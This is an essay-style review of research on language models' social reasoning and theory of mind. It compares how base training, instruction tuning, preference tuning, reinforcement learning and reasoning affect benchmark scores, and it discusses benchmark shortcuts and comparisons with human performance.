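Two social tasks may look different even if they call for similar inferences. Dutt, Rosé and Sap (2025), in *SOCIAL SCAFFOLDS*, tried to bring out the similarities by having GPT-4o write short explanations of each remark. One explanation gives the speaker's intention, another the listener's likely reaction, and a third what both people take for granted. For example, if a seller on an online market says, "Well this bike is still in good condition", the intention might be to justify the price.

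The researchers tuned a small Flan-T5 on one of six tasks and tested it on another, which gives 30 pairs. The tasks include negotiation tactics, empathy, types of argument and implicit hate. They gave the model a definition of each label and had it output "yes" or "no", so they could test it on categories that weren't in its training data. They tested each pair without examples from the new task and again after training on a few.

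Adding all three explanations significantly improved performance on the new task in 44% of cases. Adding only the speaker's intention did so in about 31%, and its overall effect was positive for 28 of the 30 pairs. Gains on the training task were mostly modest, though macro-F1 on implicit hate rose from 62.7 to 68.2. Success on the training task hardly predicted success on the new one.

In more than half the cases, even explicit statements of what people meant did not significantly improve performance. The small model also needs these explanations at test time, and a much larger model writes them. The experiment shows that a small model can sometimes use another model's social inferences on an unfamiliar task, but not that it learned to make them itself.

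### Reinforcement learning on belief puzzles

Belief puzzles suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answer. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts that end in a correct answer. In 2025 two groups tried this with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, and reached different conclusions about whether the skill transfers.

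Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained language models on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, two sets of generated stories. The hardest training questions were third-order, such as where Ana thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks the cake is. On fourth-order questions, which add one more person, training raised the accuracy of a half-billion-parameter model from 24% to 86%, compared with 46% for GPT-4o. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved from 55% to 74% on ToMi, which was not in the training data. With supervised training on the answers alone, it scored 81%.

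It is suspicious that a tiny model outperformed GPT-4o on questions about nested beliefs, and the models' written reasoning adds to the doubt. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, accuracy on Hi-ToM doubled while responses became 88% shorter. The researchers concluded that these benchmarks may not require any step-by-step tracking of what people believe.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven combinations of three datasets: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. On OpenToM, a separate set of stories, the trained versions scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model when prompted to reason. FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave. Training on its two-choice belief questions raised accuracy on them from 27% to 92%. But when asked to list who knew a given fact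 in the same kind of conversation, the trained model scored 41%, compared with 43% for the untrained model.

The reason appears to be a flaw in the data. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that a model can answer 95% of Hi-ToM's questions correctly by naming the place where the object was when the first person in the question left the scene. On third- and fourth-order questions, this rule is right 99% of the time. Four of the eight datasets they examined had shortcuts, including all those used for training in the two earlier studies. ToMi, which had seemed to show transfer, was also among the four.

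They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen on OpenToM, in which they had found no shortcut, and tested it on two other datasets.

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Supervised, answers only | 83.1 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

Reinforcement learning on OpenToM transferred to ToMATO, a set of conversations, but the gain there was 3 points, compared with 43 on OpenToM. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is harder to interpret because that dataset has shortcuts. Supervised training lowered the model's ToMATO score by 11 points. Writing out the reasoning seems to matter, since reinforcement learning without it did worse than supervised training on OpenToM.

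A more varied training set gave better results. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 3 on 700 difficult questions about beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal remarks, which experts had written to defeat shortcuts. One version rewarded only correct answers, while the full method also rewarded sound, orderly and concise reasoning. These are accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter model on six tests outside its training data.

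| Test | Before | Credit for answers only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM (predicting behaviour from what someone knows) | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| MotiveBench (people's motives) | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Hi-ToM (nested beliefs) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Social IQa (everyday events) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

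Training raised scores by an average of 14 points, and credit for answers alone accounts for about 12 of them. Part of the gain on MotiveBench is a recovery, because the same model had scored 0.79 with its reasoning switched off. On SimpleToM, training probably taught the model to use inferences it could already make. GPT-5's score on that test rose from 0.74 to 0.99 without training when the prompt also dealt with the character's mental state. Scores on white lies, where tact matters most, rose by only 4 points.

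Developers have since applied this kind of training to larger models. *ZenGen* (2026) combines supervised fine-tuning, learning from a stronger model's feedback, and reinforcement learning, and reports consistent gains over its base models on five social benchmarks. Its 27-billion-parameter version had the highest average score of all the models compared. Because the three methods were used together, it is hard to tell which of them helped.

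### What to expect near and far from the target

Training on social tasks is most promising when the task is familiar and only the data is new. *Human Behavior Atlas* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on many behavioural tasks, then fine-tuned it for one pass on unseen datasets. This model beat the same model without the behavioural training by 0.11 on sentiment, 0.03 on emotion and 0.17 on signs of depression. The earlier training had covered all three tasks with different data.

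The gains shrink on tasks less like the training task. *SocialMaze* (2025) trained two models to deduce players' hidden roles from what the players said. Accuracy on two other deduction puzzles rose by 6 to 10 points. On tasks that depend more on judging language, such as estimating a rating from reviews, it rose by 0.4 to 2.4 points, well within the margin of error of about 6 points.

A company that wants to flag rude emails and has a few thousand labelled examples should train on them, and can expect a large gain. Adding other social tasks to the training might raise the score by a few points with a strong model, as with Llama 3, or lower it by a few, as with SocKET's classifiers. If the company has only a dozen or so labelled emails, the sensible first step is to put them in the prompt, along with a description of what it means by "rude".

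Without labelled emails, the company could tune a model on public data about polite requests and offensive comments. The model would almost certainly learn to answer in the right form. Judging by Dey and colleagues' figures, which range from 29 points worse to 27 points better, it would be about as likely to judge emails worse than an untuned model given examples as to judge them better. Belief puzzles and lie detection are even less similar to judging emails, and there is little reason to expect training on them to help with rudeness.

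The company would therefore need some labelled emails for testing even if it used none for training. With 200 emails, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a loss as big as the one on hate speech, but not a gain of 2 or 3 points from the extra tasks. If rude emails are rare, the sample needs extra ones, or it will contain too few to estimate how many the model misses.

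## Larger models, preference tuning and reasoning

A company with too few labelled emails could also use a larger, newer model. Most of the weak results on social tasks came from models that are small or old by current standards, such as Flan-T5 and Llama 2. The results may reflect the limits of those models rather than of instruction tuning.

Newer models score much better, but they differ from the old ones in several ways. They are often larger, and their base training used more text. Developers have also added preference tuning and, more recently, reinforcement learning that trains a model to reason before it answers. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers need copies of the same model saved after each stage. The companies behind the strongest models do not release these copies, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo models and for the Llama models it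 has tuned.

### The same models after each stage of training

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tested six of these models after base training, after instruction tuning and after preference tuning. They also tested four base models from the Qwen 3 family, for a total of 22 models, counting each stage separately.

In their dataset, AltPrag, the model gives an explanation instead of a label. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and one asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The other might say, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker intends by one of them, and when someone might choose it over the other. GPT-4.1 then picked the better explanation from each pair. The table shows how often it picked the one from the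 later stage.

| Model | Instruction-tuned against base | Preference-tuned against instruction-tuned | Preference-tuned against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 61% | 90% | 89% |

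Instruction tuning improved the explanations of five models, but the 32-billion-parameter base model beat its tuned version in 57% of comparisons. Yu and colleagues describe the gains as holding across model families and sizes, and they don't discuss this exception. It is unlikely to be chance, because the dataset has 650 distinct conversations, which puts 57% more than three standard errors from an even split. The base model also did better against the preference-tuned version, winning 14% of comparisons while the instruction-tuned model won 8%. In the Llama family, too, instruction tuning helped the larger model less, and Sravanthi and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 2 on their benchmark of implied meaning.

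The prompts help to explain why large base models did so well. The paper calls its method zero-shot, but every prompt began with an instruction and fixed examples that Lin and colleagues devised to make base models answer like careful assistants. The examples showed the form an answer should take, which is much of what instruction tuning normally adds. OLMo 2's base models had also already been trained on instructions, because their training data included Flan.

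Preference tuning won every comparison, by the widest margins in the two largest models, but the judging may have favoured it. GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations, three of the researchers kept the half that they all approved, and another OpenAI model was the judge. This setup probably favours explanations that resemble a polished assistant's answer, which preference tuning pushes models to produce. GPT-4o strongly preferred style over correctness in Raghavendra and colleagues' tests.

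Yu and colleagues checked the judge against two trained annotators on 50 pairs per comparison. Kappa was 0.73 when comparing preference tuning with instruction tuning, and 0.56 when comparing instruction tuning with the base model. The preference tuning result is therefore better supported, though people may also reward style.

GPT-4.1 also gave a reason for each win. The most common reason was that the winning explanation identified what the speaker wanted to achieve. After preference tuning, more of the wins were for attention to roles, politeness and what suits the occasion, which is the kind of judgement a delicate email needs. But a model can learn to mention politeness more often without getting better at recognising rudeness, and AltPrag has no task that would distinguish the two. Preference tuning can also fail to carry over to new material. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning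 Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found uneven transfer between kinds of summary, advice and safety request, none of which were social tasks.

### Better base models

Size matters even before tuning. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model gave the better explanation in 66% of comparisons with the smaller one, which was trained on the same text. The amount of training text also appears to matter. A Qwen 3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on nine times as much text as OLMo 2 with 7 billion, and it averaged slightly higher, at 6.5 out of 10 compared with 6.1.

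Yu and colleagues also gave newer base models the zero-shot test of indirect answers on which text-davinci-001, an early tuned model, had scored 72.3%.

| Base model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 57.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 billion | 63.8% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 69.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 70.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 75.5% |

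A base model with less than 1% of GPT-3's parameters now does better than GPT-3 did. The objection is therefore right that some of the early shortfall was due to the models of the time. But this improvement came from base training, so it isn't evidence that instruction tuning helps. It also weakens the case that a model needs example-level instructions to understand hints. The newer scores may be inflated, because the exchanges have been public since 2020 and may be in the training text, and because base training now often includes instruction data.

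### Reasoning before the answer

Training models to reason has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming, but the evidence for social tasks is mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three theory-of-mind tests: Hi-ToM, which tests nested beliefs; ToMATO, which uses conversations; and ToMBench, which also covers emotions, desires and intentions. Each cell gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

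| Models compared | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 61 → 75 | 82 → 82 | 80 → 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69 → 55 | 78 → 75 | 76 → 80 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 56 → 48 | 71 → 65 | 67 → 73 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 59 → 68 | 73 → 71 | 75 → 78 |

Reasoning helped a little on the broadest test and hurt slightly on conversations. On Hi-ToM, it helped some models and hurt others. OpenAI's o3 did worse with more reasoning, scoring 84% on Hi-ToM at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on hard social problems.

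A technical limit may account for part of this. The researchers capped outputs at 2,048 tokens wherever they could. R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so R1 may often have been cut off before answering. In a separate trial, they stopped the small Qwen model's thinking early and made it answer, and its score rose from 48% to 71%. The score could have risen because long reasoning misleads the model or because the model had not been finishing. Zhong and colleagues also found that a simple rule answers 95% of Hi-ToM's questions. A model that abandons the rule to work through everyone's beliefs could therefore score lower while doing something closer to the intended task.

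A little reasoning helped models that don't normally do it. Prompting DeepSeek-V3 to work step by step raised its Hi-ToM score from 67% to 72%, and the same prompting raised the larger Qwen model's score from 53% to 65%.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion with stories that set traps. They wrote new stories on the principles of Ullman's altered false-belief tests and ran Claude with its thinking switched on and off. It earned 10 of 14 points with thinking and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. de Haan and colleagues infer that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding a solution already within its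 reach, and doesn't give it a new kind of social understanding.

Fourteen items are too few to settle the matter, and switching thinking off doesn't undo the training behind it, because both modes use the same parameters. To measure the effect of the training, researchers have to test a model before and after it. In such a comparison, Social-R1, which was trained on social questions, gained 14 points on average. That result doesn't show whether reasoning trained on mathematics improves social judgement, and Ni and colleagues' results on annotator disagreement suggest that it can make some judgements worse.

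### Emotions and difficult colleagues

Recent models look much better in comparisons with people than models did in earlier comparisons with trained classifiers. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. A typical question describes a worker whose unpleasant supervisor leaves, and lists five words for what the worker probably feels. The human scores come from the studies that first validated each test.

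| Test | People | Number of people | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing how to handle an emotional situation | 52% | 112 | 78% |
| Naming a likely emotion | 60% | 200 | 78% |
| Naming two blended emotions | 67% | 180 | 85% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 56% | 149 | 86% |
| Managing a colleague's emotions | 45% | 149 | 75% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Many of those people were students, and a newer online sample of 467 people averaged 62% on the original tests, two of them in short form. That reduces the models' lead from 25 points to about 19, which is still large. Schlegel and colleagues ran the models in December 2024 and January 2025. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, tied for first place with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, so reasoning was not necessary for a high score.

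A test of teamwork gave a similar result. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024), chatbots and 276 applicants for pilot training read 12 awkward situations at work and picked the best and worst of four responses. On a scale from −24 to 24, the applicants averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, about 1.6 standard deviations higher, while ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) scored about the same as the applicants. The applicants were a demanding comparison because they were well educated and wanted the job.

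Newer models still do badly on some emotional questions. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on 480 items they wrote in English and Chinese. GPT-5 identified openly expressed emotions in 60% of the English items but hidden ones in only 32%, and no model exceeded 39% on hidden emotions in English. These scores are hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include human scores, and people may find the hidden emotions just as difficult.

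### Everyday norms at home and abroad

Strimling and colleagues repeated their study of American norms with three models newer than GPT-4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the average rating than 98.7% of participants did, GPT-5 closer than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96.0%. The models tended to make the same mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 rated the appropriateness of reading in church 2.7 out of 9, whereas people rated it 6.4, and it rated waving to a friend in one's own room as quite inappropriate.

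This skill weakens outside the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. For each of 150 scenarios, the researchers divided the spread of a model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey ratings. Each model's average ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49, so the estimates varied less than half as much across societies as the ratings did.

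The models were also poor at telling which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged 0.23 to 0.33. It was highest for kissing and flirting, and lowest for ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Prompts in the local language helped only a little. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States.

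The study didn't ask people to make the same estimates, and a typical American might do no better at estimating norms in Algeria. Still, the weakness matters when a model interprets an email that says "Thanks for finally getting back to me". A model that underestimates the differences between societies is less likely to notice that a sender from another society meant no criticism by "finally".

According to *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 also expect people to punish and confront norm-breakers more than people say they would. Open models overestimated gossip most of all. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports this bias in tests where models rated people's motives. The models it tested in October 2026 included Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. A model with both tendencies might read an insulting email too kindly and then predict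 too harsh a reply.

### Belief stories since 2023

GPT-5 passes most of the story tests that earlier models failed. De Haan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the tests that van Duijn and colleagues had given to 73 children. It got full marks on both levels of the Sally-Anne story and on all seven kinds of Strange Story, including sarcasm and double bluff.

GPT-5 may be more accurate than adults at judging where someone else will look for an object. People who know where the object is tend to overestimate the chance that the other person will look there, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias in GPT-5, while GPT-4o gave erratic answers.

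Claude still made mistakes on the altered stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out, Lin moves it to a suitcase in the same room. Adu will presumably see the flower when he walks in. No model earned any points on this story. In its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would go to the chest.

### Conversation and action

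Users need a model to write good responses, but multiple-choice tests measure whether it can recognise them, so Lv and colleagues also compared pairs of models' replies in emotional conversations. GPT-5 had the second-highest average on their accuracy tests in both English and Chinese, but its replies ranked eighth of nine in English and last in Chinese. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with middling accuracy, ranked first in English. In one conversation, a woman had prepared an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then gave a list of communication strategies, while another model, Doubao, put into words the hurt she had not expressed.

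Lv and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may teach models the phrases of empathy without the reasoning. AltPrag instead suggests that preference tuning has a benefit. Neither study settles the question, because Lv and colleagues had no copies of the models from before preference tuning, and AltPrag contains no conversations with a distressed person.

The best-known interactive test is Sotopia, in which two agents with private goals, such as negotiating a price or keeping a secret, talk to each other. It has 450 tasks, 70 of them especially hard, according to *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026). In the original 2023 experiments, people did significantly better than GPT-4 on the hardest tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that all the models sometimes gave away secrets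 or broke social norms, and that good scores on static tests didn't guarantee success. In *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which strings many encounters together, models with a simple memory became worse at reaching their goals, while people consistently did well.

Predicting a conversation and conducting one seem to be partly separate skills, similar to what Riemer and colleagues found with rock, paper, scissors. On hard Sotopia tasks in *Social World Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 6.0 out of 10 as a participant and Llama 4 scored 4.5, but when the two models supplied predictions to help another agent, the results were nearly identical. The conversation partner was always GPT-4o, so the scores may not hold for conversations with people. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) included user studies and found a significant gap between models' scores on belief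 stories and their performance in live conversation.

The gap may be closing in at least one setting. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) turned belief puzzles into tasks that require action. For example, the model has to make Tom believe the cake is in the cupboard by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, rather than say where Tom thinks it is. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

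Most models were much worse at creating a false belief than at answering questions about one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to create the belief. At that ratio, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would succeed at creating a false belief about 33% of the time. GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

The human score comes from 40 people who each tried 15 tasks, after Slater and colleagues screened out those who failed a simple version. The participants used a click-and-drag interface while the models used typed commands, so the comparison isn't exact. People's success varied less across settings, such as a hospital and a wedding, than GPT-5's did.

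### Published questions and agreed answers

Some of these tests may have been in the models' training data. If memorisation explained the emotional-intelligence scores, the models' lead should be largest on tests with published questions. The lead is 18 to 26 points on the first three tests in Schlegel and colleagues' table, whose full item lists are public, and 30 points on the test of regulating one's own emotions, whose items are under copyright. Mittelstädt and colleagues chose a test with an unpublished answer key, and Claude still scored higher than the applicants. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the lead, though they are a more plausible explanation for perfect scores on Sally-Anne stories, given Claude's response about Adu's flower.

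Another problem is that the correct answers in several of the emotional-intelligence tests are based on psychological theory. In the test of managing a colleague's emotions, the answer key follows conflict-management theory on when to compromise, collaborate or give way. A model trained on the textbooks has an advantage over an office worker who hasn't read them, even if the worker handles colleagues well.

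Other answer keys come from agreement among raters. Mittelstädt and colleagues scored answers against the ratings of 109 experts. In one of the 12 situations, 59% of the applicants chose the experts' best response, but none of the five chatbots chose it in any of their ten runs. The chatbots may have misjudged the situation, or the experts' view may reflect the habits of a particular workplace. The score measures only agreement with the key, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

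Scoring answers against the average rating also favours a model over individuals. Suppose four people rate the appropriateness of singing on a bus as 1, 3, 5 and 7, for an average of 4. Each person is at least one point off, while a model that answers 4 has no error, even though nobody gave that rating. Strimling and colleagues argue that this comparison is still meaningful because people's ratings are partly estimates of a shared norm. Even so, the comparison shows only that a model can predict what people generally find acceptable.

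### No base version to compare

None of these comparisons with people included the same model before instruction tuning. The 25-point lead on emotional intelligence could come mostly from base training, with tuning only teaching the model to pick an option. It could also come largely from preference tuning, or from social questions in the developers' private training data. GPT-5's success with belief stories could have any of these causes, as well as its training in reasoning.

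Researchers could test this directly by giving the five emotional-intelligence tests to the Allen Institute's saved copies of OLMo 2 from each training stage, with worked examples in the prompt to show the base version how to answer. If the base version already matched people's scores, base training would account for most of the ability. If the score rose only after instruction tuning, and the tuning data contained nothing about emotions, that would be the clearest evidence so far that general instruction tuning improves social judgement.
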